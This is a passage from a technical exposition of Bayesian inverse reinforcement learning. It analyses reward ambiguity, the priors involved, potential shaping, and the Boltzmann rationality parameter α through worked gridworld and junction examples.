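Ng and Russell's remedy was to add preferences of their own. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, they look for one that makes the expert's action much better than the next-best action while keeping the rewards small and mostly zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) writes the program out in full. In the present notation it is

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne a_1} \Big[(P_1 - P_a)(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R\Big]_s - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

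subject to the inequalities above and to $-R_{max} \le R(s) \le R_{max}$. Each term in the first sum is the margin in one state. The second sum is an L1 penalty, which tends to push rewards to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. An extra variable for the margin in each state puts the problem into a form that a standard solver can handle, with $2Nk$ inequalities. A grid of 100 squares with four moves needs 800.

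In the indoor-outdoor example, the program maximises $(x - y) - \lambda(|x| + |y|)$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the solution is $x = R_{max}$ and $y = -R_{max}$, so the agent appears to dislike being outdoors as much as it likes being indoors. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the solution is zero reward, which the program was meant to avoid. The true reward, $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, is a solution only at $\lambda = 1$, where it ties with infinitely many others. Larger problems have the same difficulty because doubling $R$ doubles both the margin and the penalty. Unless there is a tie, the best reward is either zero or large enough to reach the bound.

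*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the margin and the sparsity as choices Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution. Neither follows from the assumption that the expert is optimal. Someone who slightly prefers one café to another has a reward with a tiny margin, yet the program maximises the margin, subject to the bound and the penalty. The 2019 paper instead requires a fixed minimum margin, which excludes zero reward, and then minimises the L1 norm. This also leaves ties in the example, because with a minimum margin of 1, the rewards $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$ and every mixture of the two minimise the norm.

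### The program as a MAP estimate

Ramachandran and Amir claim that the classical algorithm is a special case of their own. According to their Theorem 2, if the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows the full policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. They omit the proof, so we have to compare the two objectives ourselves.

A fully known policy supplies one demonstration for each state. Take the logarithm of the posterior, drop everything that doesn't depend on $R$, and divide by $\alpha$. The MAP estimate then maximises

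$$\sum_s Q^*(s, a_1, R) - \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_s \log \sum_a \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s, a, R)\big) - \frac{1}{\alpha b} \sum_s |R(s)|$$

The last term is Ng and Russell's penalty with $\lambda = 1/(\alpha b)$, so this part of the claim is right. It is useful because it relates the tuning constant $\lambda$ to how tightly the prior concentrates rewards around zero.

The other terms don't match the margin. The formula printed in 2007 lacks the middle term, so it favours only a high total value for the expert's actions, which in the example is $19x + y$. With the middle term, the formula favours a gap between the expert's action and the others, but with diminishing returns. The logarithm of a probability increases about six times as much when the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as when it rises from 0.9 to 0.99, whereas Ng and Russell's margin gives every increase in the gap equal weight. The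 table gives the solution to each problem in the example, with $\alpha = 1$ and the bound $R_{max}$ applied throughout, though the bound is too wide to affect the last row.

| Objective | Selected rewards (indoors, outdoors) |
|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's program | $(R_{max}, -R_{max})$ if $\lambda < 1$; $(0, 0)$ if $\lambda > 1$ |
| Posterior as printed in 2007 | $(R_{max}, R_{max})$ if $\lambda < 1$; $(R_{max}, 0)$ if $1 < \lambda < 19$; $(0, 0)$ if $\lambda > 19$ |
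| Posterior with the full softmax | Indoors better by 2.31 if $\lambda = 0.1$; $(0, 0)$ if $\lambda \ge 0.45$ |

For $\lambda$ below 1, the printed posterior selects a constant reward, under which waiting outdoors is as good as going in. So Theorem 2 fails for both the printed likelihood and the softmax. Also, Ng and Russell's inequalities are hard constraints, while either posterior can allow a reward that makes one of the expert's actions second best if that reward fits the expert's other actions well.

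Choi and Kim prove that several classical algorithms are MAP estimates, but only by replacing the Boltzmann likelihood with $\exp(\alpha f(D, R))$ and choosing a different $f$ for each algorithm. Of Ng and Russell's algorithms, they include only the one for sampled trajectories, which they pair with a uniform prior, so their result doesn't support Theorem 2. For that algorithm, $f$ is the estimated value of the expert's policy minus the highest attainable value. Zero reward makes both values zero, and if the estimate is accurate, no reward can score higher. Degenerate solutions can therefore remain possible in a Bayesian formulation if the likelihood is not a proper probability for the expert's actions.

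### Zero reward

Ng and Russell test whether a reward permits the observed actions, whereas a normalised likelihood measures how probable the reward makes them. Under zero reward every $Q^*$ is zero, so the softmax gives all actions the same probability. If an expert chooses among four actions ten times and picks the same one each time, zero reward gives this record a probability of $4^{-10}$, or about one in a million. A reward that makes the chosen action's $Q^*$ higher than each of the others by $3/\alpha$ gives it a probability of 0.25. If the two rewards have the same prior density, the second has about 260,000 times the posterior density of the first. A constant reward gives the record the same probability as zero reward, because it also makes $Q^*$ equal for all actions.

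This argument doesn't depend on the expert making mistakes. Suppose the expert always picks a best action and breaks ties at random. Zero reward makes all four actions tie, so the record again has probability $4^{-10}$. If the chosen action ties with one other for best, the probability is $2^{-10}$, and if it is the only best action, the probability is 1. The probabilities of the four actions must sum to 1 under any reward, so a reward that would have fitted any behaviour can't make the observed behaviour very probable.

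It matters whether the expert breaks ties afresh each time. A person who is indifferent between four cafés may pick one at random on the first day and return to it for the next nine out of habit. Under zero reward, this ten-day record would have probability 1/4, but a learner who assumed ten independent choices would mistake the habit for a strong preference. Choices in ten different states are better evidence, unless a single habit, such as always turning left, accounts for all of them.

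Zero reward is a plausible explanation when the choices are mixed, because a person with no preference could easily make them. At the junction, it gives the three left turns and one right turn a probability of 0.0625, compared with 0.105 for the best-fitting reward.

### Added constants

The softmax cancels any constant added to all rewards. To see the effect on the posterior, describe a reward function by its differences $u$ and its common level $c$. The likelihood depends only on $u$, so

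$$p(u, c \mid D) \propto p(D \mid u)\, p(u)\, p(c \mid u), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p(c \mid u, D) = p(c \mid u)$$

More data does not change the distribution of the level given the differences, which stays as it was in the prior. At the junction, with $\alpha = 1$ and the uniform prior between −1 and 1, millions of turns in a three-to-one ratio would fix the difference $x - y$ at 1.10, but the café's reward could still be anywhere between 0.10 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the library's reward would be 1.10 lower. The posterior means, 0.55 and −0.55, depend on the prior's bounds as much as on the behaviour. Under independent Gaussian priors with equal variances, the difference and the level are independent, so the observations never change the distribution of the level.

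Not knowing the reward's overall level is usually harmless, except in tasks that end. If a maze run stops at the exit, adding 1 to the reward of every step before the exit would give the agent an incentive to stay inside.

### Positive rescaling

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies every $Q^*$ by the same number. This doesn't affect whether Ng and Russell's inequalities hold, but it does change the softmax probabilities if the learner holds $\alpha$ fixed. At the junction, doubling the rewards that best fit three left turns in four would raise the predicted share of left turns to nine in ten. The likelihood depends only on the product of $\alpha$ and the rewards, so the inferred size of the rewards depends on the assumed $\alpha$.

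Perfectly consistent choices limit the size of the reward only from below, whereas mixed choices also limit it from above. For the expert who made the same choice ten times, the probability of the record was 0.25 with a gap of $3/\alpha$, and it rises to 0.93 at $6/\alpha$ and 0.9998 at $12/\alpha$. The likelihood keeps rising as the reward grows, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

### Why the flat prior fails

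The flat prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggest, $p(R) = 1$ for all real rewards, is improper, which means that its total probability is infinite. Statisticians sometimes use such priors safely, because the likelihood can fall off fast enough to make the posterior a proper distribution. Here it doesn't. At the junction, with $\alpha = 1$ and $d = x - y$, the denominator of Bayes' rule for three left turns and one right turn is

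$$p(D) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{e^{3d}}{(1 + e^d)^4}\; dd\; dy = \frac{1}{3} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} dy = \infty$$

The integral over the difference is finite, but the integral over the level is infinite because the likelihood is the same at every level. The posterior therefore can't be normalized and has no mean. The same happens in any MDP, since a constant added to the reward always cancels. With the likelihood printed in 2007, the integral diverges even faster, because that likelihood grows exponentially with the level.

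Fixing one reward at zero removes the ambiguity in the level, but the likelihood may still have an infinite integral. If the library's reward is zero and the person turns left four times out of four, the likelihood is $(e^x / (1 + e^x))^4$, which approaches 1 as $x$ grows, so its integral is infinite. With rewards on state-action pairs, any action the expert never took causes the same problem, because once its reward is low enough, lowering it further barely changes the probability of the demonstrations. A learner therefore needs a proper prior, such as a Gaussian or a bounded uniform. Ramachandran and Amir used a bounded uniform prior in their main experiments and in their proof of fast convergence, so neither depends on the unbounded flat prior.

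### Potential shaping

When rewards can depend on actions or on the next state, a much larger family of changes to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. Potential shaping assigns each state any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of every transition from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second, after discounting, subtracts the same amount. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every action value in a state therefore changes by the same amount, and the softmax probabilities stay the same. Giving all states the same potential adds a constant to the reward, so potential shaping includes the constants discussed above. Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, as Skalse and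 Abate recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Let the indoor-outdoor agent receive 1 for staying in, 0 for going in and 0 for waiting. Give the indoors a potential of 10 and the outdoors a potential of 9. The shaped rewards are

- staying in: $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$;
- going in: $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$;
- waiting: $0 + 0.9 \times 9 - 9 = -0.9$.

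The original reward function rewards the agent for being indoors, while the shaped one gives it nothing for being indoors and penalises waiting. Going in is worth 0.9 more than waiting under both, so the two functions predict the same behaviour at every $\alpha$, and no number of demonstrations can favour one over the other.

The prior has to choose between them. If $r_{stay}$, $r_{go}$ and $r_{wait}$ are the three rewards, unlimited data with a known $\alpha$ would reveal only that

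$$0.9\, r_{stay} + 0.1\, r_{go} - r_{wait} = 0.9$$

Under independent Gaussian priors centred on zero with equal variances, the posterior mean would then be about 0.45 for staying in, 0.05 for going in and −0.49 for waiting. A Laplace prior would put the MAP estimate at exactly 0, 0 and −0.9, because this reward has a slightly smaller L1 norm than the original. A learner with the Laplace prior would conclude that the agent is avoiding the wait and has no interest in being indoors. This conclusion comes from the penalty on large rewards and the discount factor, since the behaviour does not favour it over the alternative.

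Ramachandran and Amir define rewards on states alone, which removes much of this ambiguity. A shaped reward usually depends on the action even if the original did not, because different actions lead to states with different potentials. In the example, going in and waiting would need the same reward, which is possible only if the potentials are equal. The learner could then identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering rewards of this kind. But the restriction works only by assuming that the agent does not dislike waiting itself. If it does, the learner will instead infer a preference for being indoors.

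### What a complete policy reveals

Skalse and Abate settle how much a learner could infer from a complete policy, as if it had unlimited data and the right model of the expert. Their results are easier to follow if we rearrange the Bellman equation:

$$R(s, a) = \Big[V^*(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\, V^*(s')\Big] - \Big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s, a)\Big]$$

The first bracket depends only on how good it is to be in each state. The second is an action's shortfall, the amount by which it is worse than the best action in its state. Any choice of state values and non-negative shortfalls gives a reward function, provided at least one action in each state has a shortfall of zero.

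A Boltzmann policy with a known $\alpha$ determines every shortfall but gives no information about the state values. Changing the state values while keeping the shortfalls is potential shaping, and Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only ambiguity when rewards depend on states and actions. With 100 states and four actions, the policy gives 300 independent constraints on the 400 rewards and leaves the remaining 100 degrees of freedom to the prior. If rewards may also depend on the next state, the learner can't tell how an action's expected reward divides among the possible outcomes. For example, an action that leads to either of two states with equal probability might earn 1 in both, or 2 in one and 0 in the other. Skalse and Abate prove the same result for experts who follow the softmax over $Q_{soft}$.

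An optimal policy reveals much less. Even if the learner sees every optimal action in every state, it learns only which shortfalls are zero. The state values can be anything, and the other shortfalls can be any positive numbers. If the expert has several optimal actions and shows only some of them, the learner may not even recover a reward with the right optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, positive rescaling and the division of rewards among outcomes. The ambiguity left by a Boltzmann policy doesn't affect this ranking, so the learner could tell which of two mediocre policies is better. An optimal expert's policy doesn't determine the ranking, except when there is a single state with two actions. With three actions, an expert who always picks the first never shows whether the second is better than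 the third. The learner can infer how bad the alternatives are from how often a Boltzmann expert mistakenly picks them.

The ranking is guaranteed only for the transition probabilities and discount factor under which the learner observed the expert. Skalse and Abate prove that if either changes, compatible rewards may have different optimal policies, except in trivial environments where actions make no difference. Even if the change is tiny, the set of compatible rewards has a width of 1 on their measure of the distance between rewards, which runs from 0 to 1.

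The indoor-outdoor example shows how this can happen. Potentials of 0 indoors and 10 outdoors turn the original rewards into 1 for staying in, −10 for going in and −1 for waiting. At $\gamma = 0.9$ going in still beats waiting by 0.9. At $\gamma = 0.5$ going in costs 10 at once and yields a total of −9, while waiting forever yields only −2. An agent with the original reward would go in at either discount factor. More generally, for a reward that matches the observed gap, going in at a new discount factor $\gamma'$ beats waiting by

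$$0.9 - (0.9 - \gamma')(r_{stay} - r_{go})$$

so long as this is positive. However close $\gamma'$ is to 0.9, a large enough difference between the two rewards can make the expression negative.

Here the prior can rule out some rewards, as well as choose among those that fit the data equally well. If all three rewards lie between −1 and 1, the difference $r_{stay} - r_{go}$ can't exceed 2, and going in is optimal under every reward that matches the observed gap, for any discount factor above 0.45. If that bound is true, a Bayesian learner with this prior could safely transfer what it learned to a moderately more impatient agent, although the general theorem doesn't guarantee this. Transfer to a changed environment also depends on the prior. If an action never led to a certain state while the learner was watching, the reward for that transition could take any value the prior allows, and even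 a small chance of the transition in a new environment could then outweigh everything else.

### Observing several environments

A learner can also reduce the ambiguity by watching experts with the same reward in different circumstances. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can identify a reward on state-action pairs up to a constant if the experts follow the softmax over $Q_{soft}$. The result should carry over to the softmax over $Q^*$, because Skalse and Abate show that both kinds of expert leave the same set of possible rewards in each environment, and the learner keeps only the rewards consistent with both sets of demonstrations.

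Suppose that a second agent with the original reward has $\gamma = 0.5$. Its choices show that going in is worth 0.5 more than waiting. By the expression above, $r_{stay} - r_{go} = 1$, and the equation from the first agent then gives $r_{wait} = r_{go}$. The reward for staying in is therefore 1 more than the reward for either action outdoors, and only a constant added to all three rewards remains unknown. This rules out the explanation that the agent merely dislikes waiting, with a reward of −0.9 for waiting and 0 for the other two actions, because the gap would then be 0.9 for the second agent too.

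*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general case. One expert leaves as many unknowns as there are states, because a suitable reward can produce any state values. A second expert removes all but one of these unknowns if every change in the state values, other than adding a constant, would be detectable in at least one of the two environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the corresponding condition for failure. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same new reward, the learner can't distinguish the new reward from the true one. Potentials that are constant across states always allow this when scaled to the discount factors, so the reward's level stays unknown.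 A second town with the same street plan and equally patient drivers wouldn't help either, since any potential would change the reward in the same way in both towns.

The learner multiplies the likelihoods from the two environments, using each one's own $Q^*$. The posterior then narrows in directions where either likelihood alone was flat, at a rate that depends on how much the environments differ. In the example, take $\alpha = 1$ and suppose the learner already knows the first agent's gap exactly. To estimate $r_{stay} - r_{go}$ with a standard error of 1, it would need about 27 choices from a second agent with $\gamma = 0.5$, but about 48,000 from one with $\gamma = 0.89$.

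## The optimality parameter α

The figure of 27 choices assumes α = 1. By the same approximation, the learner would need about 8 choices if α were 2, and about 2,500 if α were 0.1. The learner therefore concludes more from each demonstration when α is higher.

### Log-odds per unit of reward

Ramachandran and Amir describe α as the learner's degree of confidence in the expert, which leaves it unclear what a value of 1 or 10 would mean. For a more exact definition, take the logarithm of the odds between two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state:

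$$\log \frac{p(a \mid s, R)}{p(b \mid s, R)} = \alpha \big( Q^*(s, a, R) - Q^*(s, b, R) \big)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing $a$ over $b$. These log-odds rise by α for each unit of reward that $a$ has over $b$.

α has units of one over reward, because it multiplies a difference in $Q^*$, which is an amount of reward, to give log-odds, which have no units. Suppose we measure rewards in pounds, and someone picks the better of two options 73 per cent of the time when it is worth £1 more. The log-odds are 1, so α is 1 per pound. If we measure the same rewards in pence, the difference becomes 100 and α becomes 0.01 per penny, although the person's choices are the same.

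α is not an error rate, because the same person makes more mistakes when less depends on the choice. With α at 1 per pound, they would pick the better option 52 per cent of the time for a gap of 10p and 99.3 per cent of the time for a gap of £5. With two actions, a product of α and the gap equal to 2.2 means choosing the better one nine times in ten, and a product of 4.6 means 99 times in 100.

The reciprocal, 1/α, is an amount of reward, and we can read it as the size of the noise in the expert's judgement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the model as a person who multiplies each option's value by α, adds random noise and picks the option with the largest total. Dividing the totals by α leaves the choices unchanged and makes the noise proportional to 1/α. The noise that produces a softmax has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the person in the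 example judges each option with an error of about £1.28. Some authors report 1/α instead of α, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes, so 0.1 in one paper can mean the same as 10 in another.

### The two extremes

When α = 0, the expert picks each of $k$ available actions with probability $1/k$, whatever the reward. Every reward function then gives the demonstrations the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior no matter how many the learner observes.

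To see what happens as α grows, write $\delta(s, a)$ for an action's shortfall. The log-probability of a demonstration is then

$$\log p(a_i \mid s_i, R) = -\alpha\, \delta(s_i, a_i) - \log \sum_b \exp\big(-\alpha\, \delta(s_i, b)\big)$$

In the sum, each best action contributes 1 and the other terms shrink towards zero, so the sum approaches $m(s_i, R)$, the number of actions that tie for best. If the expert's action is one of them, its probability approaches $1/m$. Otherwise it approaches zero. Provided that the prior gives positive probability to rewards under which every observed action is optimal, the posterior approaches

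$$p(R \mid D) \propto p(R) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{m(s_i, R)} \quad \text{for those rewards, and 0 for all others.}$$

This is Ng and Russell's condition applied to the observed states. The posterior weights the rewards that meet it by the prior and by the penalty for ties that already counted against zero reward. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an expert of this kind in a maze, where it picked at random among equally good moves.

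The tie penalty matters most when the learner compares a short list of candidate rewards. Under a continuous prior, exact ties usually have probability zero unless the environment forces them, for example because two actions have identical effects and rewards depend only on the state. Forced ties occur under every reward function, so their penalty cancels. At a large but finite α, the learner penalises near-ties almost as much as exact ties if the gap between the actions' values is much smaller than 1/α.

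An expert who makes even one mistake can push the posterior towards degenerate rewards. At the junction, only $x = y$ makes both turns optimal, so under a continuous prior the posterior concentrates in a band around that line, whose width is proportional to 1/α. In larger problems, a constant reward always has a total shortfall of zero, while any reward that makes one of the expert's actions a mistake incurs a penalty of α times the shortfall. Fixing the size of the reward does not always prevent this. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1, as do Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This excludes zero reward, but in Brown and Niekum's gridworlds each square has exactly one of eight features, so setting all eight weights to 1/8 satisfies the rule and still gives every square the same reward.

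At intermediate values of α, the expert's mistakes are evidence of how much worse the other actions are. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated experts in 20 random MDPs with 10 states and two actions, and gave the learner 64 candidate rewards and the correct model of the expert. After 30 observed steps, the learner assigned more probability to the true reward, as measured by average log loss, when the expert followed a Boltzmann rule with α = 10 than when the expert was perfectly rational. The two agents with different discount factors show the same pattern. The learner needed about 27 choices at α = 1 and would need only about 4 at α = 5, but it would need about 340 at α = 20, where the second agent hardly ever makes a mistake. The advantage of a fallible expert depends on the learner knowing α.

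### Reliable experts and large stakes

The last section showed that the likelihood depends only on the product of α and the rewards. It follows that α and the scale of the prior are a single setting. Write the reward as $R = \sigma U$, where σ is the prior's scale, such as its standard deviation, and the prior on $U$ has a fixed shape. Since $Q^*(s, a, \sigma U) = \sigma\, Q^*(s, a, U)$, the posterior is

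$$p(U \mid D) \propto p(U) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\exp\big(\alpha \sigma\, Q^*(s_i, a_i, U)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\alpha \sigma\, Q^*(s_i, b, U)\big)}$$

and only $\alpha\sigma$ appears in it. Take one learner whose prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 and who assumes α = 2, and another with a standard deviation of 6 and α = 1. They will reach the same conclusions from any demonstrations, except that every reward the second infers will be twice as large.

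So in this model, a more reliable expert and larger stakes have the same effect on the expert's choices. Suppose someone turns left at the junction nine times in ten, so that α times the gap is 2.2. They might be careless with a strong preference for the café (α = 1 and a gap of 2.2), or careful with a slight preference (α = 10 and a gap of 0.22). Watching more turns would give a more precise estimate of the product, but it wouldn't separate α from the gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes the same problem with human ratings, where researchers can't identify the coefficient without a calibration reward, meaning a reward they already know.

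The strengths of a person's preferences within a task can be compared without knowing α, as long as the same α applies to both choices. If someone chooses the café over the library nine times in ten and the cinema over the gym three times in four, the log-odds are 2.2 and 1.1, so the first preference is twice as strong as the second.

Shrinking the rewards in the prior at a fixed α has the same effect on the posterior as lowering α. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampling algorithm converges quickly requires the bound on rewards to shrink in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of states. They say this is not really a restriction, because the learner can scale the mean reward back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. However, with 100 states, rewards between −0.01 and 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, no reward function in the prior would have the expert choose the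 better of two actions more than 55 per cent of the time, so each demonstration would barely change the posterior. Raising α a hundredfold would restore the original problem, but the proof treats α as a constant that does not grow with $N$.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) treats this dependence on scale as a defect. It points out that when an expert pursues a series of subgoals, assuming a larger reward for a subgoal makes the expert appear more competent unless one readjusts α. It calls for a model of rationality in which replacing $R$ with $xR + y$, for any positive $x$ and any $y$, makes no difference.

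The added constant $y$ already has no effect on the softmax over $Q^*$, so the proposal would change only the treatment of $x$. That would solve the problem of units. At the junction, however, every reward that favours the café is a rescaled and shifted version of every other, so a model unaffected by both changes would have to predict the same share of left turns whether the café was slightly or much better. The learner could then infer only the direction of the preference. With the softmax, it can at least compare the strengths of preferences within a task.

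### Horizon and discounting

α multiplies $Q^*$, which adds up rewards over the future, so an expert's reliability also depends on how long the consequences of a choice last. If rewards lie between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$, action values lie between $-R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this range ten times as wide, and the same α then allows log-odds about ten times as large.

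Whether the actual gaps grow as much depends on whether the expert can undo a mistake. In the indoor-outdoor example, waiting for one step costs the agent γ, which is close to 1 at either discount factor, because it can still go in at the next step. Now suppose that the agent must choose between two rooms and can never leave the one it enters. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives nothing, so the wrong choice costs $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With α = 0.1, the agent makes the right choice this often:

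| Discount factor γ | Goes in instead of waiting one step | Chooses the better room for good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 71% |
| 0.99 | 52% | 99.995% |

At γ = 0.99, the same expert with the same α looks almost random in one decision and almost perfect in the other. To keep the permanent choice at 71 per cent, α would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.009. Without discounting, the length of the task has the same effect. If the better room gives a reward of 1 per step, the agent chooses it 73 per cent of the time in a 10-step task, and again 99.995 per cent of the time in a 100-step task.

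Some of this is realistic, since people take more care over decisions they can't reverse. But part of the effect comes from how the modeller divides up time. If the modeller replaces each step with ten shorter ones, adjusts the discount factor to match and leaves the reward at 1 per step, the gap between the two rooms becomes about ten times as large. The modeller would then have to divide either the rewards or α by about ten to describe the same person.

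### Three candidate rewards at the junction

To see how α changes a conclusion, suppose that the observer at the junction considers only three reward functions and thinks them equally likely in advance. The person prefers the café, with $(x, y) = (1, 0)$, prefers the library, with $(0, 1)$, or is indifferent, with $(0, 0)$. The observer again sees three left turns and one right turn. If $q = e^\alpha / (1 + e^\alpha)$ is the probability of choosing the better place, the likelihoods of the three rewards are

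$$q^3(1-q), \qquad q(1-q)^3, \qquad \tfrac{1}{16}$$

Dividing each by their sum gives the posterior:

| α | Prefers the café | Prefers the library | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.09 | less than 0.01 | 0.91 |

As α increases, the probability that the person prefers the café rises to about 0.60 near α = 1.4 and then falls. Above α = 2.4, indifference becomes the most probable explanation, even though the person chose the café three times out of four.

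The single right turn is responsible, as comparing the first and last candidates one turn at a time shows. An indifferent person turns left with probability 0.5, and someone who prefers the café does so with probability at most 1, so each left turn can at most double the odds in favour of the café. A right turn divides those odds by $(1 + e^\alpha)/2$, which grows without limit as α increases. At α = 1, the right turn divides the odds by 1.9, but the three left turns more than make up for it by multiplying them by 1.46 each. At α = 5, the right turn divides the odds by 75, while the three left turns together multiply them by only about 8. It would take seven left turns to offset one right turn at α = 5, and 14 at α = 10.

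If α really is 5, the observer is reasoning correctly. Someone with that α who preferred the café by one unit would turn right only about once in 149 visits, so a right turn in the first four would be surprising. The observer would be wrong to assume α = 5 for a less careful person, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds that overestimating α is particularly harmful.

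The short list of candidates also contributes. At α = 5, a person whose rewards were $(0.22, 0)$ would turn left three times in four, which fits the record as well as any reward can. If the two preferences on the list had a strength of 0.22 instead of 1, the café would have a posterior probability of 0.59. With the original list, the observer can choose only between a strong preference and none, and a right turn makes the strong one unlikely. A continuous prior would include weaker preferences, but if it were wide enough to allow both estimates, the observer would still infer a preference about five times weaker at α = 5 than at α = 1.

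The right turn affects the posterior so strongly because the Boltzmann likelihood sets no lower limit on the probability of a mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an alternative that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, in which a person follows the Boltzmann rule 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random. At the junction, the probability of a right turn would then be at least 5 per cent. With α still at 5, the posterior probability of a preference for the café would be 0.43 instead of 0.09.

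### Values in published experiments

Published values of α range from 1 to several hundred. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* alone uses four values, across tasks with different rewards and discount factors. Brown and Niekum used α = 100 for perfect demonstrations and report that earlier work with expert demonstrations used values between 25 and 500. The last column of the table gives α multiplied by a typical reward, taken to be the standard deviation of the prior, the reward for landing, or the average size of a feature weight.

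| Task | α | Scale of the rewards | γ | α × typical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 8-by-8 gridworlds, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 2 | Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, same paper | 3 | 100 for landing, −100 for crashing | 0.99 | 300 |
| Highway driving simulator, same paper | 5 | Prior standard deviation of 1 | 0.95 | 5 |
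| Small gridworld with one unknown reward, same paper | 1 | Prior standard deviation of 10 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Random 9-by-9 gridworlds, Brown and Niekum | 100 | Eight weights with absolute values that sum to 1 | 0.9 | 12.5 |

The order of the experts changes once we take the rewards into account. The Lunar Lander expert has one of the lower values of α, but by this measure it is the most reliable in the table. It picks the better of two actions 99 per cent of the time when the gap between them is only 1.5, in a game where landing and crashing differ by 200. Most of the difference between the expert with α = 100 and the gridworld expert with α = 2 disappears when we allow for the first expert's smaller rewards. The last column is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the discount factor and how easily the expert can undo a mistake.

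The value 10 from Chan and colleagues isn't directly comparable with these, because their expert expects to make mistakes later and values future states accordingly, which makes its action values lower than $Q^*$. It was also only the most informative of the values they tried for a simulated expert in their random MDPs, and they didn't recommend it as a setting.

In other work, α is partly a tuning parameter for the search. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer rewards that depend on what happened earlier, such as a reward for reaching the office only after picking up coffee. They use α = 50 in three gridworlds, including one where weak coffee earns 1 and strong coffee earns 2. They advise raising α if the inferred reward fits the behaviour badly, but warn that too high a value can trap the search, because similar rewards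 may then have extremely different likelihoods.

To keep the search moving, they raise the likelihood ratio to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is at least 200, 300 and 50 in the three tasks. With α = 50, a clear mistake that loses one unit of reward therefore lowers the log-likelihood used in the search by at most 0.25, 0.17 and 1, instead of 50. Someone who copied α = 50 without the exponent would treat every mistake as far stronger evidence than they did.

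Setting α to 1 may imply nothing about the expert's reliability. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual model of human preferences between outputs assumes a coefficient of 1. If the learned reward has no fixed scale, this assumption only sets the reward's unit, since a learner can represent a more consistent person by making the reward gaps larger. In Brown and Niekum's gridworlds, the weights have a fixed total size, so α = 1 would be a strong assumption about reliability. An expert choosing between two squares whose rewards differ by a typical weight of 0.125 would pick the better one only 53 per cent of the time, if the choice had no effect beyond the next step.

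## The posterior mean as an estimate

Once the learner has fixed α and a prior, Bayes' rule gives it a distribution over rewards, but it often has to report a single reward or choose a single policy. In Ramachandran and Amir's approach, the learner assigns a loss to each possible error, then picks the answer with the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

### Mean, median and highest peak

Let $\bar R = E[R \mid D]$ be the posterior mean. If the cost of an estimate $\hat R$ is its squared distance from the true reward, the expected cost splits into two parts:

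$$E\|R - \hat R\|^2 = E\|R - \bar R\|^2 + \|\bar R - \hat R\|^2$$

The cross term vanishes because deviations from the mean average to zero. The first part measures the posterior's spread and doesn't depend on the estimate. The second part is zero only when $\hat R = \bar R$, so the posterior mean minimises expected squared error.

If the loss is the absolute error, the best estimate is the posterior median. If the estimate for one state lies below the median, raising it slightly brings it closer to more than half of the probability and further from the rest, so the expected error falls. Lowering an estimate that lies above the median reduces the expected error for the same reason. With several states the errors add up, so the learner takes the median of each state's reward separately.

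The MAP estimate ignores the size of errors and reports the reward with the highest posterior density. The three estimates can differ even in the junction example with three candidate rewards, where the person turned left three times and right once:

| α | Mean (café, library) | Median | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.58, 0.08) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 5 | (0.09, 0.00) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

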